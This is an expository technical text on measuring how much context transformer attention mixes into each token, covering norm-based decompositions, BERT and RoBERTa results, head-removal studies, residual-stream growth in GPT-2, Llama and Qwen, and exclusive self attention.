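In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers Through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues define an attention map whose cell (i, j) holds ‖Fᵢ(xⱼ)‖, the norm of input token j's vector. Calculating the context-mixing ratio by adding up the context cells in a row generally gives too high a figure, because the ratio adds the context vectors before taking the norm.

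The two methods agree in the worked example because the vectors of A and B point in the same direction. Suppose instead that B's transformed vector is (0, 0, −2, 2). The contributions of A and B then partly cancel, and the summed context before normalization is (0, 0, −0.3, 0.3), with length 0.42. Their separate lengths are still 0.42 and 0.85, which add up to 1.27. The full-block ratio falls from 12 to 4 percent, while the share calculated from the map's cells stays at 12 percent.

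The separate norms of the context vectors can add up to more than the norm of their sum even when no vectors oppose each other. If 100 context tokens each contribute a vector of length 0.1, all at right angles to one another, the separate norms add up to 10. With a same-position part of length 4, that would make the context's share 71 percent. The summed vector has a length of only 0.1 × √100 = 1, so the context-mixing ratio is 20 percent. The separate norms never add up to less than the norm of the sum, and in a long text the difference can be very large.

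The context-mixing ratio is the right measure of how far the context as a whole moves the output. The map is better for finding which tokens were involved, because it shows two tokens even when their vectors cancel each other in the sum.

### Where the biases go

Besides the input vectors, the block adds several learned constants: the value bias b_V in each head, an output bias b_O after the heads, and the normalization's shift β. The decomposition has to account for these constants, and researchers have done so in different ways.

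Kobayashi and colleagues kept the value bias inside f(x), left the output bias out of their formulas and ignored β because it belongs to neither part of the ratio. Keeping the value bias inside f(x) divides it among the tokens according to their attention weights. A token with a weight of 0.6 gets credit for 60 percent of a constant that the head would have added anyway. Each head's weights add up to 1, so the head always adds b_V W_O in total, however it distributes its attention. (GPT-OSS is an exception, because of the extra term in its softmax.)

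In their 2023 paper, Kobayashi and colleagues instead took the value bias out of the token vectors and put all the constants in a separate vector:

b = g(b_V W_O + b_O) + β

The attention biases go through the normalization like any other part of the sum, so they are centered, divided by σ(y) and scaled by γ. Ferrando and colleagues also gave the output bias its own term, but left out the value bias for simplicity.

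How the value bias is counted can change the ratio considerably. Suppose that (0, 0, 0.5, −0.5) in each of the example's transformed vectors comes from the value bias. Token A's transformed vector is then entirely bias, so A contributes nothing of its own. Moving the bias to a separate term reduces the full-block ratio from 12 to 6 percent without changing the block's output. The separate term is better for measuring how much a position has taken from its surroundings, for the same reason as with broadcast sinks.

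Cascone and colleagues found evidence that such constants can be large in current models. For words describing sound events and their sources, they calculated how much of the score came from outside the video, audio, prompt and generated text. This share was 38 to 88 percent in the six models with value biases and 13 to 22 percent in the three without. The gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of the biases, because the share also includes what the heads read from the few template tokens at the start of the input, and the two groups of models differ in other ways.

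### Pre-norm and RMSNorm

The output of a pre-norm attention block is

yᵢ = xᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ αʰᵢⱼ fʰ(Norm(xⱼ))

This is already a sum with one term per token. Each normalization involves only one token's vector, before any mixing takes place, so the derivation doesn't need the distributive law. For RMSNorm and heads without biases, the terms are

Fᵢ(xⱼ) = Σₕ αʰᵢⱼ ((xⱼ ⊙ γ) / RMS(xⱼ)) W_Vʰ W_Oʰ

with xᵢ added when j = i.

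*Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) derives this form for Llama and Qwen to compare attention maps between models, because existing derivations covered only BERT-type models. Its formula puts γ in front of the matrices as if it were a single number, but γ has a separate entry for each coordinate, so it has to multiply xⱼ before the value matrix mixes the coordinates. The derivation also accounts for heads that share a value matrix, which is common in current models because it saves memory. Copying the shared matrix once for each head restores the usual sum, because every head still has its own section of the output matrix.

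GPT-2 applies layer normalization before attention (pre-norm), so the decomposition must again account for the mean and the shift β. In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) combined centering, dividing and scaling into one matrix for each token. Because β passes through the value and output matrices, and the value bias through the output matrix, each head adds the constant (β W_V + b_V) W_O. The paper splits this constant among the token terms in proportion to attention weight and lists the output bias separately.

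In a pre-norm block, the normalization's divisor no longer cancels in the ratio, because RMS(xᵢ) divides the heads' input but not the copy that the residual connection carries. If the block in the example is pre-norm, with the same weights and transformed vectors, the ratio is 21 percent, as in the residual-norm version, because no normalization follows the addition. If the token's input is then made ten times as long, (30, −30, 0, 0), RMSNorm still turns it into the same vector as before, so the queries, keys, attention weights and transformed vectors all stay the same. But the residual vector is ten times as long, and the ratio falls from 21 to 3 percent. The length of the residual stream therefore affects the ratio in a pre-norm model even when the heads' output doesn't change.

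The residual stream goes through another normalization before the feed-forward layer reads it. For the pre-norm models in their 2023 study, Kobayashi and colleagues widened the analysis to include that step. With RMSNorm, the distributive law takes a simpler form:

RMSNorm(y) = Σⱼ (yⱼ / RMS(y)) ⊙ γ

If this second normalization uses the example's γ, the context-mixing ratio is 21 percent in the residual stream and 12 percent in the vector that the feed-forward layer receives. Both figures are correct, so a comparison between a pre-norm model and BERT has to state which vector's ratio it uses.

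Gemma 2 needs one more change because it normalizes the attention output a second time before adding it to the residual stream. Liang and colleagues divide every attention term by the RMS of the whole attention output and multiply the result by the second normalization's weights. (Gemma stores its weights as differences from 1, so 1 + γ replaces γ.) The residual vector doesn't go through this step, so the divisor again stays in the ratio. With second-normalization weights of 1, the example's attention output grows from a length of 1.34 to 2, and the context-mixing ratio rises from 21 to 28 percent. The ratio would still be 28 percent if the heads' output were a hundred times shorter, because the second normalization would stretch it to the same length. A short transformed vector in Gemma 2 therefore makes a small contribution only if the rest of the attention output is longer.

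## The token's own share measured in BERT and RoBERTa

In 2021, Kobayashi and colleagues measured the context-mixing ratio in masked language models, which learn to fill in blanked-out words. They studied 32 models by their count: BERT in sizes from 2 to 24 layers, 25 more BERT-base models trained from different random starting points, and two sizes of RoBERTa, a 2019 model that keeps BERT's architecture but changes its training. Their main data were the 992 Wikipedia sequences from the 2020 study, with about 12 percent of the tokens masked. They also used shorter texts: movie reviews, news, and sentences from ten other genres.

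### Average ratios and their range

The table gives the mean ratio in percent over all tokens and layers on the Wikipedia data, with the lowest and highest values in parentheses.

| Version of the ratio | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1 (45.0–100.0) | 95.8 (3.8–100.0) |
| Attention norms | 85.2 (4.9–100.0) | 84.4 (13.8–100.0) |
| Weights with an assumed half share | 48.6 (22.5–50.0) | 47.9 (1.9–50.0) |
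| Norms with the residual | 22.3 (2.0–65.7) | 19.6 (1.8–69.9) |
| Norms with residual and normalization | 18.8 (1.3–61.3) | 16.2 (1.5–73.4) |

BERT-base takes almost everything from the context when judged by attention weights, but only 18.8 percent when judged by the vectors that leave the attention block. At that ratio, the context part is a little under a quarter as long as the token's own part. Most of the difference comes from the residual connection, which lowers the ratio from 85.2 to 22.3 percent. The assumed half share gives 48.6 percent, more than twice the measured ratio.

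The token's own input dominates a typical block, but its share varies widely. At some positions in BERT-base, the context part is almost absent, and at others it is longer than the token's own part. In BERT-large, the full-block ratio ranges from 1.6 to 86.6 percent.

The average varied little with the text, from 18.3 to 18.8 percent across the four datasets, although the Wikipedia sequences averaged 122 tokens and the news sentences only 21. Across the 25 copies of BERT-base, the mean was 17.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. The original BERT-base is about three standard deviations above that mean, so details of training could easily cause a gap of about one percentage point between two models.

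### Layers and masked tokens

The ratio tends to fall with depth. The rank correlation between a layer's number and its average ratio was −0.67 in BERT-base and −0.98 in RoBERTa-base, where the ratio falls at almost every layer. Early layers thus take in more context, relative to what they preserve, than later layers, which mostly pass on their input.

In the middle and deep layers of BERT-base, the ratio for [MASK], the token that stands in for a hidden word, was 19 to 30 percent, compared with 15 to 20 percent for all tokens together. The other models and datasets also had relatively high ratios for [MASK] in these layers. This is expected because the embedding of [MASK] is the same whichever word it hides, so the model can only work out the word from its surroundings.

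Even at 30 percent, the same-position part is more than twice as long as the context part. But the token's own input already includes context from earlier layers, so this does not mean that the vector mostly describes the [MASK] symbol. The ratio measures only how much context a single block adds.

Kobayashi and colleagues argued that the training task favors a low ratio for the other tokens. BERT's training selects 15 percent of the tokens for prediction, replaces most of them with [MASK] and a few with random words, and leaves the rest unchanged. In ordinary text nearly every word fits, so the right prediction at most positions is the word already there. Training therefore rewards a model for mostly preserving its input. This is consistent with an earlier finding that the original token can still be identified from BERT's internal vectors. The argument does not apply directly to models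 that predict the next token, since they have to output a different word from the one they just read.

The results for the [CLS] token fit the training task less neatly. BERT uses this token to predict whether the second passage in a pair really follows the first, a task RoBERTa isn't trained on. In BERT-base and the smaller BERTs, the ratio for [CLS] peaked in the last or second-to-last layer, while in both RoBERTa models the ratio for the equivalent token peaked in the first. BERT-large was also trained on the task, but its ratio peaked in the first layer too. Kobayashi and colleagues noted that BERT-large's later layers still mix a relatively large amount of context into [CLS].

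### Common and rare words

The ratio also varies with word frequency. Kobayashi and colleagues used the same frequency ranks as in 2020, in which rarer words have higher rank numbers. In BERT-base, rank and full-block ratio had a correlation of −0.54. Rarer words tended to have lower ratios, meaning they kept more of their own vector and took in relatively less context than common words such as "the". The ratio computed from attention weights had a weak correlation with rank in the other direction, at 0.16.

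Kobayashi and colleagues compared this with how researchers often give common words less weight when adding up word vectors to represent a sentence, because these words reveal little about the topic. BERT appears to have learned something similar. However, the ratio describes only what happens at the common word's own position. The 2020 finding that common words have shorter transformed vectors is better evidence of how much they contribute to other positions.

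They also suggested that this might explain why summing BERT's output vectors gives poor sentence representations. In older word vectors, length reflects a word's importance, so a simple sum gives more weight to informative words. BERT's normalization makes the vectors similar in length, and a word's importance may instead affect how much context its position takes in. They did not test this idea.

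The frequency result depends heavily on model size. The correlation was −0.71 in BERT-large but only −0.02 in BERT-medium, and positive, between 0.19 and 0.42, in the three smallest BERTs. Kobayashi and colleagues suspected that a model needs enough capacity to learn the pattern. They could not check RoBERTa because they could not reconstruct its training text to count the words.

Normalization weakens the correlation between frequency and mixing in BERT-base and makes it vary more between training runs. When the ratio included the residual connection but not normalization, the correlation in BERT-base was −0.84. Across the 25 copies, this version averaged −0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.02, while the full-block version averaged −0.36 with a standard deviation of 0.10.

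### Why the ratio is low

If the attention output were as long as the vector that the residual connection carries, the ratio would be close to 50 percent. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed two reasons why the attention output is shorter and one reason why the ratio falls further after the addition.

Their first reason is that the value and output matrices shrink the vectors that pass through them. To estimate by how much, they made the simplifying assumption that all heads in a layer use the same attention weights, which lets them add up the heads' matrices into a single map. They then calculated what this map does to a random vector x with d coordinates drawn from a standard normal distribution. Such a vector has a length of about √d. After the map, its length is about √(σ₁² + … + σ_d²), where the σ's are the map's singular values, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks vectors along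 d perpendicular directions. The expansion rate is the second length divided by the first:

expansion rate ≈ √(σ₁² + … + σ_d²) / √d

A rate below 1 means the map shortens a typical random vector. The table compares the rate, averaged over the layers, with the measured ratios in percent.

| Model | Layers | Expansion rate | Ratio before normalization | Full-block ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 1.86 | 37.8 | 37.3 |
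| BERT-mini | 4 | 1.24 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| BERT-small | 4 | 1.31 | 29.6 | 27.2 |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 0.87 | 20.9 | 18.7 |
| BERT-base | 12 | 0.88 | 22.3 | 18.8 |
| BERT-large | 24 | 0.80 | 19.1 | 14.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 12 | 1.30 | 19.6 | 16.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 24 | 0.94 | 19.8 | 19.7 |

Ranking the six BERT models by expansion rate gives the same order as ranking them by the ratio before normalization. Larger BERTs shrink the vectors more and mix in less context. But they also have more layers and longer vectors, so the table can't show that the shrinking causes the lower ratio.

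RoBERTa-base contradicts the explanation. Its matrices lengthen a random vector by 30 percent, about as much as those of BERT-small, yet its ratio before normalization is 19.6 percent, compared with 29.6 percent in BERT-small. RoBERTa-large has a much lower expansion rate than RoBERTa-base but almost the same ratio before normalization.

The shrinking is also too weak to account for the low ratio in BERT-base. Suppose all the input vectors were alike and the context received 97 percent of the attention weight. With an expansion rate of 0.88, the context part would be 0.97 × 0.88 = 0.85 times as long as the residual vector. If we ignore the small amount the token draws from itself through attention, the ratio would be 0.85 / 1.85, or 46 percent. With an expansion rate of 1, it would be 49 percent, so the shrinking of random vectors explains about 3 points of a gap of more than 25. The real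 input vectors are not random, and the matrices may shrink them much more. The transformed vectors of different tokens also point in different directions, so they partly cancel when a head averages them.

The second proposed reason is that heads put large weights on short vectors, as they do with [SEP] in BERT. This could help explain the result for RoBERTa-base, but Kobayashi and colleagues measured the relation between weights and vector lengths only in BERT-base. They did not calculate how many points this effect lowers the ratio by in any model.

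The third reason is the scaling vector γ in the normalization. Kobayashi and colleagues concluded that γ gives more weight to the coordinates in which the residual vector is large. On average this holds for all eight models in the table, but the effect is small, ranging from 4.2 points in BERT-large to 0.1 in RoBERTa-large. The effect also makes RoBERTa-large's full-block ratio higher than RoBERTa-base's, against the trend in BERT. At some positions, normalization may instead increase the context's share, as in BERT-medium, where the highest ratio rose from 49.2 to 65.2 percent. The layer's second normalization, after the feed-forward layer, tends to have the opposite effect to the first.

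### Can the low ratio explain why heads are dispensable?

Several earlier studies had found that removing or overwriting attention heads did surprisingly little damage. Kobayashi and colleagues suggested that the low ratio may explain this. If a block passes on mainly the token's own input, changing what attention adds should have little effect on the output. They didn't test this by comparing ratios with the damage from removal, and the earlier studies offer other explanations.

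Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, set the outputs of attention heads to zero in two trained models: BERT-base, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows logically from another, and an English-to-French translation model with 16 heads per layer. In the translation model's encoder, removing a single head made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of 96 heads, and half of those removals improved the translations. When they removed many heads together, starting with the least important, they could remove about 40 percent of BERT's heads and 20 percent of the translation model's before performance suffered noticeably. Performance dropped sharply when they removed more.

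The sharp drop is easier to explain by redundancy than by a low ratio. If several heads do similar work, a model can lose some of them without harm until too few are left. Michel and colleagues accordingly called a head redundant only "given the rest of the model". They found that the attention from the translation to the source sentence was far more sensitive to removing heads. Keeping only the best head in the last layer of this attention lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points, from 36.05. This attention has a residual connection too, so a residual connection alone does not make heads dispensable. However, nobody in these studies measured the ratio there, and it may be higher.

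Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed even more heads from translation models. They continued training an English-to-Russian model with a penalty for each active encoder head. On news text, the model lost only 0.15 BLEU points after dropping 38 of 48 heads. On movie subtitles, it lost 0.25 points with just four heads left. With four heads across six layers, at least two layers had no attention and depended on the residual connection to carry the vectors forward.

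This shows how much a residual connection can do, but the remaining heads also adapted. Voita and colleagues had identified heads with specific functions, such as attending to the neighboring word or linking a verb to its object. Those heads were removed last, and as others disappeared, some heads that had tracked neighboring words also began to track grammatical relations. The model could compensate during further training, so the small loss does not mean that the missing heads had contributed little.

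Theory also gives a reason to expect spare heads. In the simplified model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), the number of removable heads is close to the total number of heads minus the number of features they have to detect. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) likewise interprets the results of Michel, Voita and their colleagues as signs of redundancy.

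The other two studies made attention uniform instead of removing it. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, replaced a head's learned attention weights with 1/L for every token in a text of length L. In every task they tried, doing this to some heads improved the results, by up to 1.2 percentage points for a single head. Making the whole first layer uniform raised accuracy by 3.2 points on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On two much larger datasets, making a layer uniform could lower accuracy, but by at most 0.2 points. Kovaleva and colleagues attributed their results to BERT having more parameters than it needs, since many heads repeated the same few patterns.

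A uniform head still mixes in context, giving 99 percent of its weight to other positions in a text of 100 tokens. The experiment therefore shows that one layer's learned attention weights often matter little, but it doesn't show that the model can do without the other tokens.

Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing*, made the attention uniform in one layer of BERT-base at a time and replaced that layer's value matrices with the identity matrix. They then used the layer's vectors to predict brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. The change improved predictions from layers 1 to 6 for contexts of up to 25 words, but worsened those from deeper layers, except the last. They also tested the models on grammatical agreement, and at least one model with uniform attention in an early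 layer did significantly better than the original on eight of the 13 kinds tested.

The low-ratio explanation predicts the opposite of the observed depth pattern. The ratio in BERT-base is higher in early layers than in late ones, so disturbing attention should do the most damage in early layers. Toneva and Wehbe found that early layers benefited and most deep layers suffered. The early heads may learn patterns that a simple average can replace, while the deeper heads attend more selectively. If so, the damage would depend on what the heads select, and the amount of context they add would predict it poorly.

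### Replacing the pattern or removing the context

A low ratio implies that any change to the context part, whether rearranging it or removing it, should do little harm. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested both in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*. They replaced every head's attention weights with that head's average weights over many texts, so that the mixing continued but no longer depended on the input. For comparison, they let each position attend only to itself, or set the attention to zero. They kept the model's parameters fixed and trained a small classifier on its vectors for each task. The table gives the scores for RoBERTa-base, where 1 is perfect.

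| Task | Original attention | Average weights | Own position only | No attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names of people and places | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Detecting sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Labeling parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Using fixed average weights lowered performance only slightly on most tasks, but removing the context lowered it a great deal wherever a word's role depends on its neighbors. In the same model, RoBERTa-base, the context makes up an average of only 16.2 percent of a block's output by norm. That small share, added in each of 12 layers, is evidently indispensable for recognizing names. The low ratio therefore can't be a general reason to consider attention safe to discard.

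Fixing the weights lowered scores by an average of 8 percent across six models and six tasks, and the models that performed best to begin with lost the most. Scores fell more on masked-word prediction, the task on which the models had trained, than on the other tasks. Hassid and colleagues thought this was because the models were so specialized in that task, rather than because the task depends more on attention.

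Some of the damage from removing attention probably comes from giving the later layers vectors unlike those they were trained on. Models trained without attention avoid this problem but still do badly. In *Deconstructing Attention* (2025), language models of 500 million parameters with standard attention had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) of 38.1 on Wikipedia text. Perplexity rose to 79.9 with a simplified form of attention and to 993.5 with a feed-forward network in place of attention.

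The norms are more useful for explaining which heads can be removed with little loss. *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) sorted the heads of BERT-large by their attention patterns and removed whole groups without retraining. Removing all the "vertical" heads, which attend mostly to the same few tokens from every position, lowered accuracy on a question-answering test by less than 1.5 percent. Removing all the "diagonal" heads, which attend mostly to nearby positions, made the model useless. Kovaleva and colleagues found that vertical patterns mainly reflect attention to [CLS] and [SEP]. Since [SEP] has a short transformed vector, many vertical heads probably add little to the residual stream, so norm-based attribution would predict a small loss from removing them.

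More recent work on language models separates the effects of the pattern, the context and further training. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 124 million parameters and took the quarter of its heads whose attention weights varied least between texts, fixing those weights at their averages. Fixing them halfway through training raised the final perplexity by only 0.8 percent, and by 0.5 percent in a model with 1 billion parameters. Fixing them after training, when the model had no chance to adapt, raised the smaller model's perplexity by 8.2 percent.

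Keeping the fixed mixing was also better than removing the same heads, as long as both models trained on the same amount of text. With half of the heads affected, perplexity rose by 2.5 percent when their mixing was fixed and by 3.0 percent when they were removed. Li and colleagues also found that the size of a head's output predicted the immediate damage from fixing that head alone less well than a score based on the cosine between vectors.

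## The token's own share in current pre-norm language models

BERT always adds the attention output to a vector of roughly standard length. In pre-norm models, which include most current language models, the length of the residual stream can grow from layer to layer, and it affects the context-mixing ratio as much as anything the attention heads do.

Nobody seems to have published a figure comparable to BERT-base's 18.8 percent for a current model. Liang and colleagues derived the decomposition for Llama and Qwen, but they used it to compare attention maps between models. Other researchers have measured the quantities that determine the ratio: the length of the residual stream, the length and direction of the attention output, and how much of that output comes from the token itself.

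### How a growing stream dilutes attention

The heads of a pre-norm layer receive a normalized vector, so their output doesn't depend on the norm of the residual stream. If that output has norm 2 and the stream has norm 10, the output makes up 2/12, or 17 percent, of the sum of the two norms. If the stream has norm 40, the same output makes up only 2/42, or 5 percent.

The stream's growth rate depends on the directions of the vectors that the sublayers add. If every sublayer adds a vector of norm 1 at right angles to all the others, the stream has norm √n after n additions, and the hundredth vector is about a tenth as long as the stream it joins. If all the vectors point the same way, the norm is n, and the hundredth vector is only about a hundredth as long as the stream. The stream shrinks only when a sublayer adds a vector that points partly in the opposite direction. Figliolia and Millidge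 (2026) note in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* that this is unlikely to happen consistently by chance in vectors with thousands of coordinates. They also note that early in training the sublayer outputs tend to point the same way as the embedding, so growth can be close to linear.

A model could compensate by learning larger weights in its later layers. Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay, a penalty on large weights that most developers use in training, discourages this. Figliolia and Millidge add that normalization removes the length of each token's stream from the layer's input, so the layer can match its output only to the average length. The output is too small for tokens with an unusually long stream and too large for those with a short one.

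### Growth in GPT-2 and later models

The norm of the residual stream grows with depth in trained models. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, ran dozens of prompts through GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. The norm rose by about 4.5 percent per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. In the smallest GPT-2 model, it grew faster than exponentially. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth by a factor of 4.3 in that smallest model, 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base and 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B over the layers it analyzed.

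As the stream grows, the attention output's share falls only if the output grows more slowly than the stream. In GPT-2 XL, the attention and feed-forward outputs both grew at about the same rate as the stream, although the attention output seemed to grow more slowly from about layer 30. The example with a fixed output of norm 2 therefore doesn't describe most of GPT-2 XL's layers.

Layer outputs can grow with the residual stream despite the normalization because later layers have larger weights. Heimersheim and Turner found that the combined value and output matrices of the heads grow at roughly the same rate as the attention output. They also fed random vectors of a standard size into the feed-forward layers, and the outputs grew at the observed rate between layers 30 and 43. Only the growth rates match, however. For attention, an estimate of the output size based on random vectors was about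 five times too large, perhaps because real heads put much of their attention weight on a first token that adds little.

Their preferred explanation is that a pre-norm model can drown out old information more easily than it can delete it. To delete a feature, a layer has to write its exact negative, but the layer's normalized input doesn't show how long the feature is. A feature of length 3 in a stream of norm 10 has the same length after normalization as a feature of length 12 in a stream of norm 40. Writing a vector of length 3 in the opposite direction removes all of the first feature but only a quarter of the second. The model can instead write each new feature 4.5 percent larger than the last. Over the 36 layers of steady growth, this reduces an old feature's share of the stream to about a fifth of what it was.

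Several models from the research group EleutherAI are exceptions, because the norm of the residual stream falls in parts of them. Cancellation must therefore be possible, perhaps because a model can learn to predict the stream's norm. The norm also follows an irregular curve at the first position. That position can't attend to any other, so a given start token always produces the same vector there, and the model can learn to cancel it exactly. Heimersheim and Turner offer their explanation of why growth might be useful as a guess. Their measurements of the weights support only their account of how the growth happens.

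### Attention and feed-forward outputs in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3

Csordás and colleagues measured the stream and the sublayer outputs in three sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. They used ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, because earlier studies had found math to be the most sensitive to removing layers. Let h be the stream that enters a layer, a the layer's attention output and m its feed-forward output. The relative norms are

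‖a‖ / ‖h‖ for attention and ‖m‖ / ‖h + a‖ for the feed-forward layer.

In the example above, the relative norm of attention falls from 0.2 to 0.05. In Llama 3.1 70B, the relative norms stay fairly steady through the first half of the layers, then drop sharply near the middle, most of all for attention. They rise again only in the last few layers. The 8B and 405B models show the same drop.

In the Qwen 3 models, by contrast, later layers keep contributing at a more stable level, especially in the 14B model. In the 32B model, the early layers contribute less than the late ones. So although a pre-norm design makes it harder for late layers to contribute, it doesn't determine how much they contribute in a trained model.

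The directions of the sublayer outputs also change near the middle of the network. Csordás and colleagues computed the cosine between each output and the residual stream it joins. A cosine near zero means that the sublayer adds something new, a negative cosine means that it erases part of the stream, and a positive cosine means that it strengthens what the stream already contains. In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine is near zero in the first layer, which suggests that this layer mainly gathers information from neighboring tokens. The cosine is then mostly positive for a stretch of layers and mostly negative for the rest of the first half. It becomes positive again around the middle, where the relative norms drop. The other Llama and Qwen models show a similar pattern.

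The part of an output that is parallel to the stream changes only the stream's length, which the next normalization removes. An attention output of norm 2 at right angles to a stream of norm 10 turns the stream by 11 degrees, while one at 45 degrees turns it by only 7. The late attention outputs in Llama are short, and part of their length doesn't change the direction that later layers receive.

Csordás and colleagues give two reasons for caution about the cosines. Models probably store many features in overlapping directions, so a vector can't be divided neatly into old and new information. And if a layer erases one feature while writing another, a single cosine will reflect the erasure but not the new feature.

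### Skipping layers for current and later tokens

Because a short vector might still matter, Csordás and colleagues also skipped layers. They ran a prompt normally, ran it again without one layer's output, and measured how much the outputs of all later layers changed. They recorded the largest change over all positions and prompts, in case some layers matter only occasionally. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half changed the later layers' outputs a lot, and skipping one in the second half changed them much less. Skipping a late layer still changed the predicted probabilities about as much as skipping an early one, so the late layers are needed for the prediction but work mostly independently of each other.

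A second version tested the effect on later tokens. The researchers picked a position at random, skipped the layer only up to that position, and measured changes only at later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few layers at the very top. The same pattern appeared in Llama's instruction-tuned version and, less strongly, in Qwen 3.

A layer's output at one position can affect later positions only through attention in deeper layers. The result therefore shows that attention in the second half of the model uses little of what second-half layers added at earlier positions. Late attention may still use the context, because skipping a late layer leaves the first half's output in the residual stream, where late heads can still access it.

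In another experiment, the researchers removed that information too by replacing one token's whole vector at a chosen depth with an uninformative average. They then checked how much the answer changed. On an arithmetic problem, replacing any token affected the answer until about the middle of Llama 3.1 but did little after that. The pattern was less clear on questions that required combining two facts, but the model's second half again hardly used the earlier tokens. These tests examined individual prompts, so they are weaker evidence than the layer-skipping results.

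The second half instead refines the next-token prediction. When Csordás and colleagues converted intermediate vectors directly into predictions, those predictions started to approach the final one around the middle of the model. They also tested 20 questions at each difficulty level of a math dataset, and 20 questions for each number of required facts, and found no sign that harder questions used more layers.

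Qwen 3 32B is again an exception. Its early layers seem to make little use of each other's results from earlier positions, and integration across positions starts only around layer 40. One layer moves most of the information. Csordás and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold outside the Llama and Qwen families, and they can't explain how models solve harder problems without using more layers. Still, they consider it wasteful for a model to use half its layers to adjust probabilities.

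### How much similarity accumulation produces by itself

Small updates to a large stream leave neighboring layers with nearly the same vector, so this similarity alone doesn't show that the model isn't using its depth. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) calculated how much similarity to expect even if every layer does something completely different.

They compared the vectors of each pair of layers over 10,000 web passages, using a similarity score between 0 and 1 that ignores rotation and overall scale. For a model with L layers, their effective depth amounts to

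D = L² / (sum of all L × L similarities).

If every two different layers have similarity 0, only the L comparisons of a layer with itself contribute, each with similarity 1, so D equals L. If all layers are identical, every similarity is 1 and D equals 1.

Now suppose that each layer adds an equally large update that is unrelated to all the others. The stream after layer 16 consists of 16 updates, and the stream after layer 32 contains the same 16 plus 16 more. Their similarity is 16/32, and in general it is ℓ/m for layers ℓ and m with ℓ < m. The whole table then sums to L(L + 1)/2, which gives

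D = 2L / (L + 1).

This is 1.94 for 32 layers and below 2 for any number of layers. A model with 64 layers can therefore have an effective depth of 2 even if every layer adds something entirely new.

Fifteen of the sixteen language models in the study, from the Pythia, OLMo 2, Qwen3.5, Llama and Mistral families, had an effective depth 20 to 44 percent below this reference. Gemma 3 12B was above it, but fell below when the researchers normalized each token's vector, which removed the influence of some extremely long vectors at the first position. The gap came largely from similarity between the updates, since different layers tend to add related vectors, and not from differences in the updates' size.

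Training changed the ratio of effective depth to number of layers only modestly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio was 0.035 with random weights and 0.046 after training. Gahtan and colleagues conclude that a low ratio mostly reflects the geometry of accumulation and isn't evidence that a model underuses its layers. Within the Qwen3.5 family, models with a lower ratio scored higher on MMLU, although they were also larger.

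This weakens any argument that small relative norms or similar neighboring layers mean depth is wasted. But it doesn't explain the sharp drop in the middle of Llama. With equal, unrelated updates, the relative norm falls as 1/√n, so it would decline by only about 1 percent between the 40th update and the 41st. It also doesn't affect the skipping experiments, which tested what happens without a layer. The best reading of both studies is that Llama's late layers matter for the current prediction, but later positions make little use of their results.

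### Attention to the token itself

The norm of the attention output does not measure context alone, because each position also attends to itself. Suppose the stream is (10, 0) and attention adds (1.2, 1.6), a vector of norm 2. The attention output then makes up 17 percent of the sum of the two norms. If the token's own contribution through attention is (1.2, 0), the context part is (0, 1.6) and the same-position part is (11.2, 0), so the context-mixing ratio is 12.5 percent. If the token's own contribution is (−1.2, 0) instead, the context part is (2.4, 1.6), with norm 2.9, and the same-position part is (8.8, 0), so the ratio is 25 percent. Relative norms, such as those for Llama, would be the same in both cases.

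Attention weights can't show how large a token's own share is, because much of the weight may go to an attention sink that adds little to the output. *Contribution Weights* (2026) confirms that this happens in LLaMA models.

In *Exclusive Self Attention*, Zhai (2026) studied a language model with 1.3 billion parameters on 1,024 training sequences of 2,048 tokens each. For each head, Zhai measured the cosine between the current token's own value vector and the weighted sum of the value vectors, before the output matrix was applied. The cosine was high on average and tended to increase with depth, because tokens gave relatively high weights to their own positions and the value vectors within a text tended to point in similar directions.

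Zhai calls this the attention similarity bias and considers it wasteful. The residual connection already carries the token's own vector to the feed-forward layer, so a head that reproduces that vector has less room for information from the context.

### Removing the token's own direction

Exclusive self attention, or XSA, removes this similarity. If yᵢ is a head's weighted sum at position i and vᵢ is the token's own value vector, XSA replaces yᵢ with

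zᵢ = yᵢ − ((yᵢ · vᵢ) / ‖vᵢ‖²) vᵢ

This is a projection. It takes away whatever part of yᵢ lies along vᵢ and leaves the part at right angles to it.

The projection removes more than the token's attention to itself. Suppose the token has value vector (2, 0) and weight 0.2, and a single context token has value vector (1, 1) and weight 0.8. The head's sum is (0.4, 0) + (0.8, 0.8) = (1.2, 0.8). Deleting the token's own term would leave (0.8, 0.8), but XSA leaves (0, 0.8) because it also removes the part of the context vector that points along (2, 0). *Looped Diffusion Transformer* (2026), which uses XSA in another kind of model, makes the same point in general form.

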